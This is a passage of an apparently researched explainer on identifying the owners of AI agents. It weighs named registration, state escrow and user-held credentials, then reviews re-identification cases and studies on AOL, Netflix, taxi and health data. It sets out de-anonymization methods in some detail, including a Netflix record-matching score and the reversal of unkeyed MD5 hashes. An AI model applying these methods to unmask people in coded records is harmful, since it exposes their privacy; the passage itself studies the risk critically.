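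Domain names suit companies that already have well-known ones. A sole trader could use a domain that doesn't reveal their name. The company that sold it would usually know who they were, much as a broker knows the customer behind a code in CAT. An overseer would have to ask that company for the trader's identity, and the company might be abroad.

A related open standard, the Agent Name Service, also builds on domain names and includes public logs that people can audit. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, adopted it on 10 November, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring Verifiable Identity and Discovery* (2026). It is unclear whether Singapore's demonstration used the standard. Public logs make false registrations easier to spot, but they also give attackers the list they need to reverse plain hashes.

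The American proposal has a narrower purpose. Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, said in August that the government had no unified way to identify an agent across its agencies. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares the ID he wants to a digital birth certificate, which would be the basis for deciding what each agent may do. These agents would work on government systems, so the proposal would have little effect on the privacy of someone like the foundry's owner.

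The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up agent identity at its November meeting in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), a commentary by a digital identity consultant, describes a session on OAuth that covered the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. Another session covered tracing what agents do under delegated authority.

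Flanagan observes that a service can verify an agent's permission to act without learning who gave it. She worries more about services exchanging information to decide whether to trust an agent, because this could let them follow one person across contexts. Her example is an agent looking for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets its user to a job interview without their employer finding out. Those instructions would reveal much more than a list of the airline websites the agent visited. An audit trail that recorded why the foundry agent acted, as well as what it did, would be similarly revealing.

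### Who should hold the name

Most companies that sell identity systems for agents assume that no agent should be anonymous. The best argument for naming every principal is that other people can then protect themselves without waiting for an official to act. A customer cheated by an agent can sue its principal, and a marketplace can refuse a known cheat who returns with a new agent. Naming principals also means that no official holds a secret power to identify them, which could be abused. Errors are also easier to notice when records carry names, as the SEC acknowledged when it removed names from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

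Most companies lose little privacy by being named, because their identities are already largely public, but individuals lose far more. Flanagan mentions people who use agents because of a disability, or to look for new work without their current clients knowing. The foundry's owner would have to show a name to every service the agent used, and any of those services could sell the name or lose it in a breach.

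State escrow offers the most to people who fear businesses more than their government. An exchange cannot sell or leak a name it never received, so the protection does not depend on the exchange keeping its promises. The state can also find an owner who refuses to cooperate. He et al. point out that remote financial services almost everywhere already have to identify their customers, so complete anonymity is unrealistic for agents that move money or make contracts. In their view, an agent whose owner nobody could trace would have immunity.

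They go further and argue that a harmed party has a remedy only if the action can be reliably traced to a legal person. This seems too strong. A compulsory deposit or insurance policy could compensate the victims of a faulty agent without anyone learning the owner's name. But it would do less to deter a manipulator who expected to make more than the deposit.

Escrow is a poor choice where the government is the greater danger. He et al. say it should be used only where courts credibly restrain the authority that traces people, and they admit that their design doesn't address the fear that one such power will set a precedent for others. They decline to judge whether China, where they built the system, meets this condition, calling that a legal question beyond their expertise. They therefore haven't shown that the system is appropriate there by their own test.

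With user-held credentials, the owner keeps proofs of identity on their own device and chooses what to reveal, as in the European Union's digital identity wallet. The foundry agent could prove that it is allowed to trade futures without anyone adding it to a national file of agents. A later government would then have no such file to search, which is the strongest reason to prefer this model for someone who distrusts the state.

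He et al. object that an owner could choose to reveal nothing, and that nobody can approve disclosures one by one for an agent that makes thousands of decisions. The exchange could partly address these problems by refusing agents that withhold information it needs and letting owners set standing rules. But an exchange that required the owner's name would hold that name again, and without this requirement an overseer could not find an owner who withheld it.

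They also point out that the EU's current technical framework could let the issuers of these credentials track how people use them, which EU law forbids without permission. The framework's credential formats show the same issuer signature every time someone presents a given credential. An issuer that saw a presentation, perhaps with a shop's help, could recognise its signature and work out whose credential it was. The anonymous credentials of Camenisch and Lysyanskaya avoid this because the holder proves possession of a signature without showing it.

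Their system also shows that user-held credentials and escrow can work together. The owner holds the credential, and a record contains the owner's encrypted identity only when the service requires it. The futures exchange could require it for every order, while a restaurant could take a booking from the same agent without it. For individuals, this seems better than one rule for everything an agent does, while companies could simply give their names. Legislators would still have to decide which activities justify escrow and resist adding to the list.

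Any form of escrow becomes harder to use across borders. If the foundry's owner registered the agent in China and it traded on a European exchange, the exchange might be able to check the proof, but its regulator would depend on Chinese authorities for the owner's name. The two sides do not yet have an agreement on recognising agent identities. He et al. argue that countries with strong courts must refuse tracing requests from countries without them unless the requests meet the receiving country's legal standards, and they predict that the agent economy will split between these two groups of countries.

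## Published cases in which coded records were traced to people

Escrowed identity sets conditions for learning a principal's name, but an attacker who can work out the name from the records doesn't have to meet them. Between 2006 and 2017, journalists and researchers identified people in four large sets of records that companies or public bodies had released without names.

### AOL's search logs

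In the summer of 2006, a team at the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches that some 657,000 Americans had made over three months. The team hoped to help academic researchers, but AOL later said nobody had authorised the release. Each user appeared under a number AOL had assigned, and the internal system that supplied the data did not record screen names.

AOL user 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a nearby subdivision, and for several people with the surname Arnold. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how these searches led reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. She recognised the searches when a reporter read some of them to her.

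The reporters could identify the person without reversing the number because they had the searches and knew that one person had made them all. Anyone in Lilburn might have searched for a landscaper, but few people there would also have searched for that subdivision and several people named Arnold.

AOL's spokesman knew of no other users who had been identified, although several bloggers claimed to have identified some. Someone had to read through Arnold's searches to identify her. Language models can now do much of that reading, as a researcher later showed using interviews published by the AI company Anthropic.

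The searches were misleading even after they were traced to the right person. Arnold had looked up hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, which might suggest that she was ill, but she told the reporters that she often researched her friends' ailments. Someone who traced linked records to the foundry's owner could similarly mistake an innocent hedge for manipulation.

### The Netflix Prize ratings

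In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way of recommending films. It published 100,480,507 dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers, for contestants to use. It removed everything except the ratings and dates but kept each subscriber's ratings together. Netflix assured customers that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves reliably, because the sample was small and the company had altered some of the data.

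Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested this claim. They imagined an attacker who knows roughly how a target rated a few films and when. The attacker compares this knowledge with every record in the file, and each film adds points to a record's score:

points = (e^(−r/1.5) + e^(−d/30)) / log n

Here r is the difference between the known rating and the recorded one, in stars, d is the difference between the dates, in days, and n is the number of subscribers who rated the film. (The paper prints the exponents without minus signs, but close matches score highest only with them.)

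Suppose the attacker is wrong about a film's rating by one star and its date by 14 days. The two terms in the brackets are then 0.51 and 0.63. They add up to 1.14, compared with 2 for a perfect match, so the right record still gets 57% of the possible points for that film. If the attacker is completely wrong about another film, the right record gains little or nothing from it but is not eliminated. A simpler method in the same paper scores each record by its worst-matching film, so one bad mistake would eliminate the right record.

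Dividing by log n gives more weight to obscure films, because far fewer people could match on them by chance. A film that 100 subscribers rated counts 2.5 times as much as one that 100,000 rated.

The highest-scoring record might still belong to a stranger, since most subscribers were not in the published file. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore measure how far the best score stands out by dividing the gap between the best and second-best scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely all the scores vary. They call the result the eccentricity. If the best score is 1.2, the next is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the eccentricity is 3. They accept a match only if the eccentricity is above 1.5. To test this rule, they searched for randomly chosen subscribers, then deleted those subscribers' records and searched again. The algorithm usually found the record when it was in the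 file and reported no match after it was deleted.

Very little knowledge was enough to single out most subscribers:

| What the attacker knows | Share of subscribers singled out |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of which may be completely wrong, with dates up to 14 days out | 99% |
| Two ratings, with dates up to 3 days out | 68% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most rated, two of which may be wrong, with no dates | 84% |

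When two ratings did not single out a subscriber, the attacker was about as uncertain as if choosing among eight equally likely records. The restriction to less popular films in the last row is not a great obstacle, because 80% of subscribers had rated at least ten such films.

These percentages come from simulations in which Narayanan and Shmatikov took the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records and added errors. They measure how easily someone who knows a few of a person's ratings can find the rest, but not how often an outsider could learn those few. Narayanan and Shmatikov say that a conversation with a colleague about films might be enough to learn them.

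Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried a real source, the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, often under their own names. The site's terms of service restricted automated collection, so they used only a few dozen profiles. The algorithm matched two of them to Netflix records, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, while nearly all the others scored no higher than 2. They could not independently confirm the two matches, though a coincidence seems very unlikely. They call the result a proof of concept and warn that it does not indicate what percentage of IMDb users could be found.

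One of the two had rated political documentaries and religious films on Netflix but not on IMDb, and Narayanan and Shmatikov guessed at his politics and religion from these ratings. Arnold's case is a reason to be careful with such guesses.

The researchers also asked some acquaintances for their rating histories from the Netflix website, and found two more subscribers in the published file this way. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed for one person and 5 of 229 for the other, so Netflix had altered the data far too little to hide anyone.

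### New York's taxi trips

In 2014 Chris Whong obtained records of more than 173 million New York taxi trips through a freedom of information request and put them online. The records included the time and exact location of each pickup and drop-off. The city had replaced each driver's licence number and each taxi's medallion number, which is displayed on its roof, with a hash made using MD5, an old hash function, without a key.

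Vijay Pandurangan, a software developer, looked into a driver who seemed to be doing an implausible amount of business. The driver's code was the MD5 hash of the single character 0, which was probably a data error but showed how the city had made all the other codes. Pandurangan counted about 3 million possible licence numbers and 19 million possible medallion numbers. He hashed all of them in less than two minutes and decoded the entire file in less than an hour on about ten computers.

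Public lists connect licence numbers with drivers' names, so anyone could have identified the driver of every trip, estimated the drivers' incomes and inferred where they lived. Pandurangan mentioned these lists but did not publish the names. He recommended random numbers or encryption with a secret key, either of which would have stopped this attack.

Neither measure would have fully protected the passengers, who could be identified even though the records contained no code for them. *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* (Narayanan, Huey and Felten, 2015) points out that a stalker who saw someone get into a taxi could find the trip by its time and place and learn where the person went. Repeated trips between a strip club and the same address would probably reveal where a customer lives or works.

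Gawker's *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip* describes how trips were matched to time-stamped photographs of celebrities in which the taxis' medallion numbers were visible. Coding the medallion numbers with a secret key would have made this harder, because nobody without the key could have used a number from a photograph to look up the taxi's trips, but the time and place might still have been enough to identify a trip.

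Drivers could still have been identified if their codes had been random. A passenger who knew the driver's name could have found their own trip by its time and place, read the driver's code from it and then looked up all the driver's other trips.

In response, the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission stopped releasing codes for drivers and vehicles. In NYU Wagner's *NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission Hackathon* (2016), an invitation to find a safer method, the commission acknowledges that omitting them makes the data less useful. Overseers of AI agents could not do the same, because they need the codes to link records.

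### Australia's medical bills

In August 2016 Australia's Department of Health published 30 years of medical and prescription bills for about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population. The department encrypted patients' and doctors' ID numbers, removed some rare events and shifted every date by up to two weeks.

The following month, three researchers at the University of Melbourne worked out from the department's description how it had encrypted the doctors' numbers. They reversed the encryption and told the department, which took the file offline. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) write in *Health Data in an Open World* that any standard encryption method, or a random number for each doctor, would have prevented this.

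They then showed that they could find patients without decrypting anything. From Wikipedia and news stories, they collected the birth years of well-known Australians and the dates of their children's births, sports injuries or operations. They used these facts to run 43 searches, seven of which matched exactly one patient each.

Culnane and colleagues think three or four of the seven matches are right. The file covered only a tenth of Australians, so it should have included about four of the 43 people they looked for. They may therefore have found nearly all of those who were in it, which would mean high recall, but their precision was only about 50%.

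The researchers rejected one match with a senator who had publicly reported having tuberculosis. The file contained one man of the right age who had taken the test for it, and because the disease is so rare in Australia, they were at first fairly confident that he was the senator. But separate statistics for the whole population showed four such tests in his state, age group and period, and the match turned out to be false.

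A company with its own named records would have much better information to start from than Wikipedia. Culnane and colleagues suggest that a health insurer could add up what the government had paid towards a customer's treatment in a year, then look for the same total in the file. Of the 2.1 million patients with bills in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a unique total.

Australia's privacy regulator nevertheless reported that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable" under the Privacy Act. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), by the same team, objects that the team had already confidently identified several patients. Their 2017 report is more cautious about individual matches, but even three correct matches would be hard to reconcile with the regulator's conclusion.

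### What a strong key would have prevented

The four cases had three causes, and a better code would have removed only one of them.

| Whose records | How attackers identified people | Would a strong key have stopped it? | How many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL users | Identifying content | No | One confirmed |
| Netflix subscribers | Match with auxiliary data | No | Two from public profiles, unconfirmed; two acquaintances who supplied their ratings |
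| New York taxi drivers | Reversible code | Yes | Potentially every driver |
| New York taxi passengers | Match with auxiliary data | Only in part | Some celebrities |
| Australian doctors | Reversible code | Yes | Potentially every doctor |
| Australian patients | Match with auxiliary data | No | Seven matches, of which three or four are probably right |

In the electricity example, a secret key or a random token would keep outsiders from reversing the foundry agent's code as Pandurangan reversed the drivers' codes. Neither would help if the records' contents identified the owner. The agent's outage notice might mention a repair "at the Mill Lane foundry", and anyone who read the linked file would know whose trades it contained. Logs of an AI agent's instructions are probably more like AOL's searches than Netflix's ratings, because people write instructions in ordinary language and include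 names and places without thinking about it.

A customer could also match the file with facts they remembered, such as which week the foundry closed for a holiday and roughly when its generator broke down. Scoring every agent's file against these facts, as Narayanan and Shmatikov did with films, could single out the foundry even if one date were wrong. The agent's thinly traded regional futures would carry much more weight in the score than a popular contract, just as an obscure film does. The foundry's broker, which knows the owner's name and every trade, could find the file even more easily and then read the furnace schedule.

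A new code may not help once a record has been matched to a name. Narayanan and Shmatikov warn that after someone has linked a viewing history to a name, the viewer can't safely mention any of those films under a new pseudonym. If the registration office gave the foundry agent a new code after an investigation, one old trade or outage in the new file could be enough to link it to the owner.

Overseers' files would also be more complete than the Netflix and Australian samples. Many false matches arise because the true match is missing from the data. If every agent had to register, an attacker who found a single matching file could rule out that error.

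However, all four sets of records were public, while overseers would presumably keep theirs confidential. An attacker would have to work for an overseer, steal the file or receive it from someone else. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a paper on medical notes, finds no published methods for identifying patients when strict controls limit access and prevent matching with outside data. Such controls would be difficult to apply fully to the foundry's records, because an analyst could look up the public outage register on a phone.

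### Whether the famous cases mislead

People remember these cases because the attacks succeeded, and some experts argue that they exaggerate the danger. In *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) searched for published attacks up to October 2010 in which someone had identified people or matched their records. They found 14, including those on AOL and Netflix. The average success rate was 26% overall and 34% for health data, but these figures were very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 5% to 48% and 0% to 74% respectively.

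In 12 of the 14 attacks, the data did not meet existing standards for de-identification. One such standard, Safe Harbor in the US health privacy rules, requires the removal of 18 kinds of detail, including names, account numbers, most locations smaller than a state, and any part of a date more precise than the year. In the only attack on health data that met a recognised standard, researchers identified 2 of 15,000 people (0.013%).

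The 26% average is a poor guide to an attacker's chances because the studies counted different things. For AOL, El Emam and colleagues divide the one person identified by all 657,000 users, although the reporters needed only one person for their story. For Netflix, they count two successes among 50 IMDb users. If Netflix had chosen its sample at random, only about six of the 50 would have been in the published file, even if all 50 had been subscribers. El Emam and colleagues themselves say that the attacks varied too much to support strong conclusions.

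Barth Jones (2015) makes the related criticism that research on re-identification often confuses being unique in a sample, being unique in the population and being identifiable. The Australian senator's case illustrates the first distinction, because only one man in the sample fitted but four tests in the population did. The second distinction matters because a person can be unique in the population and still be safe from an attacker who doesn't know the facts that make them unique. Culnane and colleagues accept both distinctions but reply that identification is easy if those facts are on the internet and the person is in the file.

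The review's lead author had a commercial interest in the subject. *Correction* (2015) adds that he had founded a company, Privacy Analytics, which the original paper had not disclosed. He and his co-authors also all worked as consultants on de-identification. These interests are a reason to check the review's judgements carefully, but its main finding, that most of the attacked data had weak protection, is correct for at least AOL and Netflix.

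Critics of de-identification reply that published attacks are only part of the total. Narayanan and colleagues point out that academics rarely publish a second use of a known method, and that criminals have no reason to announce their successes. El Emam and colleagues cite an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry, an attack the banker was unlikely to publish. They add that failed attacks also go unpublished because they are less interesting. They calculate that 23 unpublished attacks with a 10% success rate would significantly lower the average success rate, while 65 with a 30% rate would significantly raise it. They consider unpublished attacks on this scale plausible.

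A more important reply for linked agent records is that Safe Harbor suits short records better than long histories. A hospital visit that gives only a patient's birth year, state and diagnosis could belong to many people, but in years of film ratings, trades or furnace schedules, almost any combination of a few entries may be unique. Narayanan and colleagues note that even strong supporters of de-identification recommend tight legal restrictions on access to such detailed data.

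The two sides still disagree sharply about de-identification in general. Narayanan and Felten (2014), in *No silver bullet*, claim that there is no evidence that it works "either in theory or in practice". El Emam and Arbuckle, in *De-Identification*, call this claim misleading. The 0.013% result is some evidence that de-identification can work in practice, at least for short records and the attack the researchers tried.

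But that success has little relevance for overseers, because they could not do their job with records that met the Safe Harbor standard. With only the year of each event, the futures regulator could not tell whether the foundry agent bought its futures before or after posting the outage notice.

Case reports are good evidence that an attack is possible. Arnold's confirmation alone proves that someone can trace a coded record through its contents, and the Netflix matches make it very likely that someone can also do so using public profiles. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* uses case reports in this way, favouring verified attacks to learn which features of the data made them work.

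Researchers can't tell from the published cases how often attackers succeed, because nobody knows how many others tried and failed, or succeeded and kept quiet. To estimate the success rate, they would have to choose the targets in advance and count every failure and success. Statistical studies of how many people can be singled out by a few facts can supply part of the answer, but they don't establish whether an attacker would know those facts.

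## How few facts single out one person: statistical studies

Statistical studies of re-identification take everyone in a population and count how many of them a few facts would fit uniquely.

### Measuring facts in bits

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) uses the term quasi-identifier for a set of details that together fit only one person, or very few, and so can identify them. Thousands of people share each birth date, but a birth date, sex and postcode together may fit just one. For the foundry, a quasi-identifier might be a contract it traded, the hours its furnaces ran and the week its generator was off. The principals who share a combination of details form its anonymity set.

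The bit is the usual measure of how far a fact narrows the search. One bit halves the number of candidates. A fact that fits one principal in 1,024 provides 10 bits, because halving the candidates ten times leaves one in 1,024. Narrowing 10 million principals to one takes log₂(10,000,000), or about 23.3, bits.

Suppose the foundry's owner is one of 10 million principals. The futures record is worth 10 bits, the electricity record 9 and the outage notice 8, if the notice gives only a region and a week. Suppose also that the facts are independent, which means that principals who fit one record are no more likely than others to fit the next. The bits then add up:

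| Records the attacker can combine | Bits | Other principals expected to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Futures | 10 | 9,800 |
| Electricity | 9 | 19,500 |
| Outage notice | 8 | 39,000 |
| Futures and electricity | 19 | 19 |
| All three | 27 | 0.07 |

Each record alone leaves thousands of candidates. With all three linked, there is about a 93% chance that nobody else fits.

Real facts are rarely independent. Firms with electric furnaces are more likely than other firms to trade electricity futures and to own a generator. If one in eight of the principals who fit both the futures and the electricity records also fits the notice, instead of one in 256, the notice adds only 3 bits. The total is then 22 bits, and on average 2.4 other principals still fit.

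An unusual combination of facts has the opposite effect and makes a person easier to single out. Sweeney describes a Chicago postcode that was mainly a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. Being under 65 is common, but in that postcode it was almost enough to identify someone. Few firms would choose to use more power at peak times in a week when their generator was down, so the foundry agent's week might stand out more than one would expect from each fact separately.

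### Birth date, sex and postcode

Sweeney estimated that birth date, sex and five-digit postcode were likely to single out 87% of Americans in 1990, or 216 million of 248 million. Her estimate fell to 53% when the town replaced the postcode, and to 18% when the county did.

She used census tables that gave the number of residents in each postcode by age band. For people aged 19 to 24, there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 possible combinations of birth date and sex. She counted all of a postcode's residents in that age band as likely to be unique if there were 4,380 or fewer of them, and none if there were more.

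This rule can be badly wrong. If 4,380 people had birth dates and sexes spread at random over the 4,380 combinations, only about 37% would have a combination to themselves. Adding one more resident would hardly change that percentage, but the rule would then count nobody as unique.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, estimated that sex, postcode and date of birth together singled out 61% of Americans in 1990 and 63% in 2000. The paper used the number of men and women of each age in each postcode and assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. If n men in a postcode are the same age, the chance that a given man shares his birthday with none of the others is (364/365)^(n−1). This is 58% for a group of 200, about the median size for people under 50.

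Golle lacked details of Sweeney's method, so he could not explain why their results differed, but he suspected that the 1990 census tables were partly responsible. Her counting rule probably also contributed, because it treats everyone in a fairly full group as unique.

People who are not unique may still have little protection. Golle found that birth date, sex and county singled out only 14.8% of Americans but left 43.6% in groups of five or fewer. Using the year of birth instead of the full date protected people much more. Combined with sex and postcode, it singled out just 0.2%.

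These results also show the limits of adding up bits. Cook calculates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that postcode, sex and birth date provide 29.7 bits of information if they are independent. Singling out one of 330 million Americans takes about 28.3 bits. Even if every combination were equally common, nearly a third of people would share theirs with somebody else by chance. An attacker therefore needs several bits more than the minimum to be confident of a match.

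### Places and purchases

A person visits hundreds of places, and almost any few of those visits may be enough to single them out. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) examined 15 months of phone location records for 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location every hour, to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, singled out 95% of the people.

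De Montjoye and colleagues found that making the records coarser reduced uniqueness surprisingly little. Uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so making the records ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth.

*Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) found a similar result in three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. An attacker might know that someone went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant the next day. Four such facts singled out 90% of cardholders. Knowing roughly how much the person spent raised the share singled out by 22% on average.

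The researchers then grouped the shops into clusters of 350 and the dates into periods of 15 days, and kept only rough prices. Four purchases singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%. Blurring the data therefore protects people much better from an acquaintance who knows a little about them than from a company with its own records.

People with high incomes were somewhat easier to single out than those with low incomes (93% against 88%). The best predictor of the difference was how people divided their time among shops. Similarly, a principal whose agent uses many services in varying proportions would probably be easier to find than one whose agent repeats a single task.

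Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people, although critics had argued that earlier results like this held only in fairly small populations. The researchers could prove only a minimum of 22%, but a fifth point raised this minimum to 87%.

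### When the records cover only some people

The phone and card studies both describe someone as identified when only one record in the file fits. The main criticism is that somebody outside the file, such as another bank's customer, may fit too, as the Australian senator's false match illustrates.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, report that some statisticians and companies regard uncertainty about whom a record belongs to as a form of protection. In the paper's example, a health insurer publishes coded records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds one record that matches an employee's birth date, sex, postcode and cancer diagnosis. The insurer could reply that the record may belong to one of the other 99,000 customers.

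Rocher and colleagues respond by calculating how likely the match is to be right. Let p be the probability that a random person has the combination, and let n be the size of the population. Then

chance that nobody else has it = (1 − p)^(n−1)

chance that the match is right = [1 − (1 − p)^n] / (np)

The second chance is higher because an attacker who has to choose between two people is still right half the time.

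They applied this to Sweeney's best-known case. In 1997 she found the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, using his postcode, birth date and sex. They estimated a 58% chance that these details were unique to him and a 77% chance that her match was correct, so the critics were right that three facts left considerable doubt. If the record had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

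It is hard to estimate from a small sample how common a full combination of values is. One model does this by learning how common each value is and how strongly the attributes are related. Researchers tested it on 210 populations, built from censuses and surveys, where they could check its estimates. When they trained it on 1% of the US records, about 5% of the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not in fact unique.

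The paper's most famous figure is that 15 attributes would make 99.98% of people unique. This is the model's estimate for Massachusetts, not a count, and the abstract extends it to all Americans. The model assumes that the sample is random or that the publisher has supplied weights to correct it.

### From unique to named

To name someone who is unique in the population, an attacker must still find the same facts listed with a name. Sweeney's team tried this with the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers make health and genetic information public. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that 579 of the 1,130 profiles the team reviewed gave a birth date, sex and postcode. By comparing these with voter lists and other public records, the team put names to 241 of the 579 profiles (42%).

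*How unique am I?*, the AboutMyInfo page for Sweeney's project, reports that 84% of the names were right, or 97% if nicknames count as correct. Precision was high, but recall was only 35% to 40%, well below Golle's estimate of the share of Americans who are unique. The volunteers were not a random sample, but gaps in the public records probably account for some of the difference.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argues that the experiment is not evidence against de-identification. This is reasonable, because the Safe Harbor standard would have removed the full birth dates and postcodes.

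Two sets of records may also have too little in common to match. Almost everyone has a unique face and a unique genome, yet *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* reports that matching faces to genomes rarely succeeded. The success rate was fairly low even when the researchers used people's actual visible traits instead of predicting them from photographs.

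An attacker who accepts approximate matches can also find the wrong person. Suppose the attacker has 100 facts about the foundry, and a stranger's record fits each by chance one time in ten, or ten facts on average. If the attacker accepts any record that fits at least 20, about one stranger in 500 will pass, which makes 20,000 false matches among 10 million principals. Requiring 30 lowers the rate to about one in 40 million. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) derives the general rule that, if the cut-off is a fixed multiple of the number of matches expected by chance, the population in which false matches stay rare grows exponentially with that number. Like the bits calculation, this rule is less reliable when facts are correlated.

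### Recognising people by their contacts

An overseer might change an agent's pseudonym regularly so that nobody can link its old and new records. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, tested whether people's records could still be linked through their habits. They used 35 weeks of call and text records from 43,606 phone customers.

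A neural network summarised each person's week as a list of numbers, based on habits such as how many people they contacted and how long they waited between calls. It was trained to produce similar lists for two weeks of the same person's records and different lists for different people. To find a target, the attacker summarised one known week of their records and looked for the closest match in an earlier coded file. The attacker could not look for the same friends in both, because contacts had different codes in each person's records.

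| What the attacker has for the target's week | Correct after 1 week | Correct after 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own calls and texts | 14.7% | 5.8% |
| Those of the target's contacts as well | 52.4% | 24.3% |

A random guess would be right once in 43,606 tries. With the contacts' records, the right person was among the ten closest matches 77% of the time after one week. Accuracy dipped in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that the network matched people by their routines.

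The experiment made the attacker's task easier by always including the target in the file. Few people could obtain a full week of someone's calls and those of everyone they spoke to, but a phone company or an intelligence agency could.

People can also be recognised by other habits, at least for a while. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* describes splitting ten hours of a person's browsing in half and deriving a short fingerprint from each half. The two halves matched for 60% to 90% of people, depending on the fingerprint's length. Habits drift over longer periods. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* found that the 3.5 million people in its data gradually took up new apps and dropped old ones.

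### How accuracy falls as the population grows

An identification method that works on 43,606 people may fail on 10 million, because more strangers will resemble the target. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) present a way to predict this drop in accuracy from a small experiment.

Their law is based on anonymity sets, which are groups of people with identical records. An attacker who guesses among three such people is right a third of the time. On average, the attacker makes one correct identification per set, so accuracy equals the number of sets divided by the number of people.

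As the population grows, each new person either joins an existing set or starts another. The law treats this as a Pitman-Yor process, a standard statistical model in which

chance of starting a new set = (α + d × k) / (α + m)

Here m is the number of people so far, k is the number of sets, and α and d are constants fitted to the experiment. If d is 0, new sets become rare as the population grows, and accuracy soon falls. If d is close to 1, most newcomers are still unlike everyone before them, and accuracy falls slowly.

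Rocher and colleagues convert the two constants into the entropy, the average number of bits the facts are worth, and the tail complexity, which measures how much of the population belongs to rare sets. They use tail complexity to explain why the popular rule that 33 bits can identify anyone on Earth is misleading. The rule is based on 2³³ being about 8.6 billion, but it assumes that all combinations are equally common. For facts worth 40 bits on average, the law's forecast for the world's population falls from 99% to 45% as the tail grows heavier.

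If a method identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, the law predicts that it will identify about 21% in a group of 10,000. Rocher and colleagues tested the law on 476 accuracy curves. For a population ten times larger than the one in the experiment, forecasts were typically off by about 5 percentage points for fixed facts such as birth dates, 4 for lists such as purchases, and 10 for machine-learning methods. For a population a hundred times larger, the errors were about 12, 10 and 18 points.

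The law predicts that one facial recognition system would correctly identify 62% of people from a single photograph among all 7.53 billion humans. It also predicts that accuracy falls quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people for a method based on writing style and for the version of Creţu's method that uses only direct contacts. These forecasts call for caution because the face experiment covered a million people and the writing experiment only 500.

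The forecast for direct contacts seems to conflict with the 2022 paper, in which Creţu and colleagues reported that accuracy fell only slowly as they added people. But their main result also used the contacts' own records, which carry much more information. *Expanding the attack surface* likewise reports a slow decline for methods that recognise people by their movements or grocery shopping. How well a method scales seems to depend heavily on the kind of record, so overseers could not apply a figure from phone data to electricity schedules, but they could run a small experiment on their own records and use the scaling law to extrapolate.

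Rocher and colleagues note that even an average accuracy of 5% leaves some people identifiable, likely those with unusual records. The studies are not all independent of one another, because de Montjoye co-wrote the ones on phones, cards, contacts and scaling, but Sweeney's and Golle's work supports the general finding for simpler facts.

### What joining domains adds

Linking records across domains makes identification more likely, as the bits calculation shows, and means that identification exposes more. Joining records over time has a similar effect. *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics* followed age, sex and postcode over 11 years and found that people became easier to identify as their address history grew. An overseer that keeps the same code for an agent for years would create a comparable trail.

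Separate codes in each domain reduce this risk, though an attacker might rejoin the files by comparing behaviour. Creţu and colleagues matched calls with other calls, which have much more in common than a purchase of futures and an outage notice do. But if the foundry agent regularly acted at two services within the same second, a few dozen paired timestamps might be enough to connect its codes.

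### When many principals run the same agent

The people in these studies chose their own routes, shops and friends, but many principals may run nearly identical agents. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million principals use the same product, which shifts their electricity use at the same minute in response to the same prices. Recognising the product gives an attacker about 10 bits of information but leaves 10,000 candidates. If the product also times their futures trades, the trade times add almost no information, so adding the bits from both records would greatly overestimate the risk.

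The agents would still differ wherever their owners do. The foundry's agent, for example, schedules furnaces of a certain size, trades contracts for a certain region and follows its owner's instructions. Software may also keep a steadier routine than a person because it takes no holidays, which could make an agent easier to recognise months later. A model update might change that routine overnight, but it would probably do so for every customer of the product at once.

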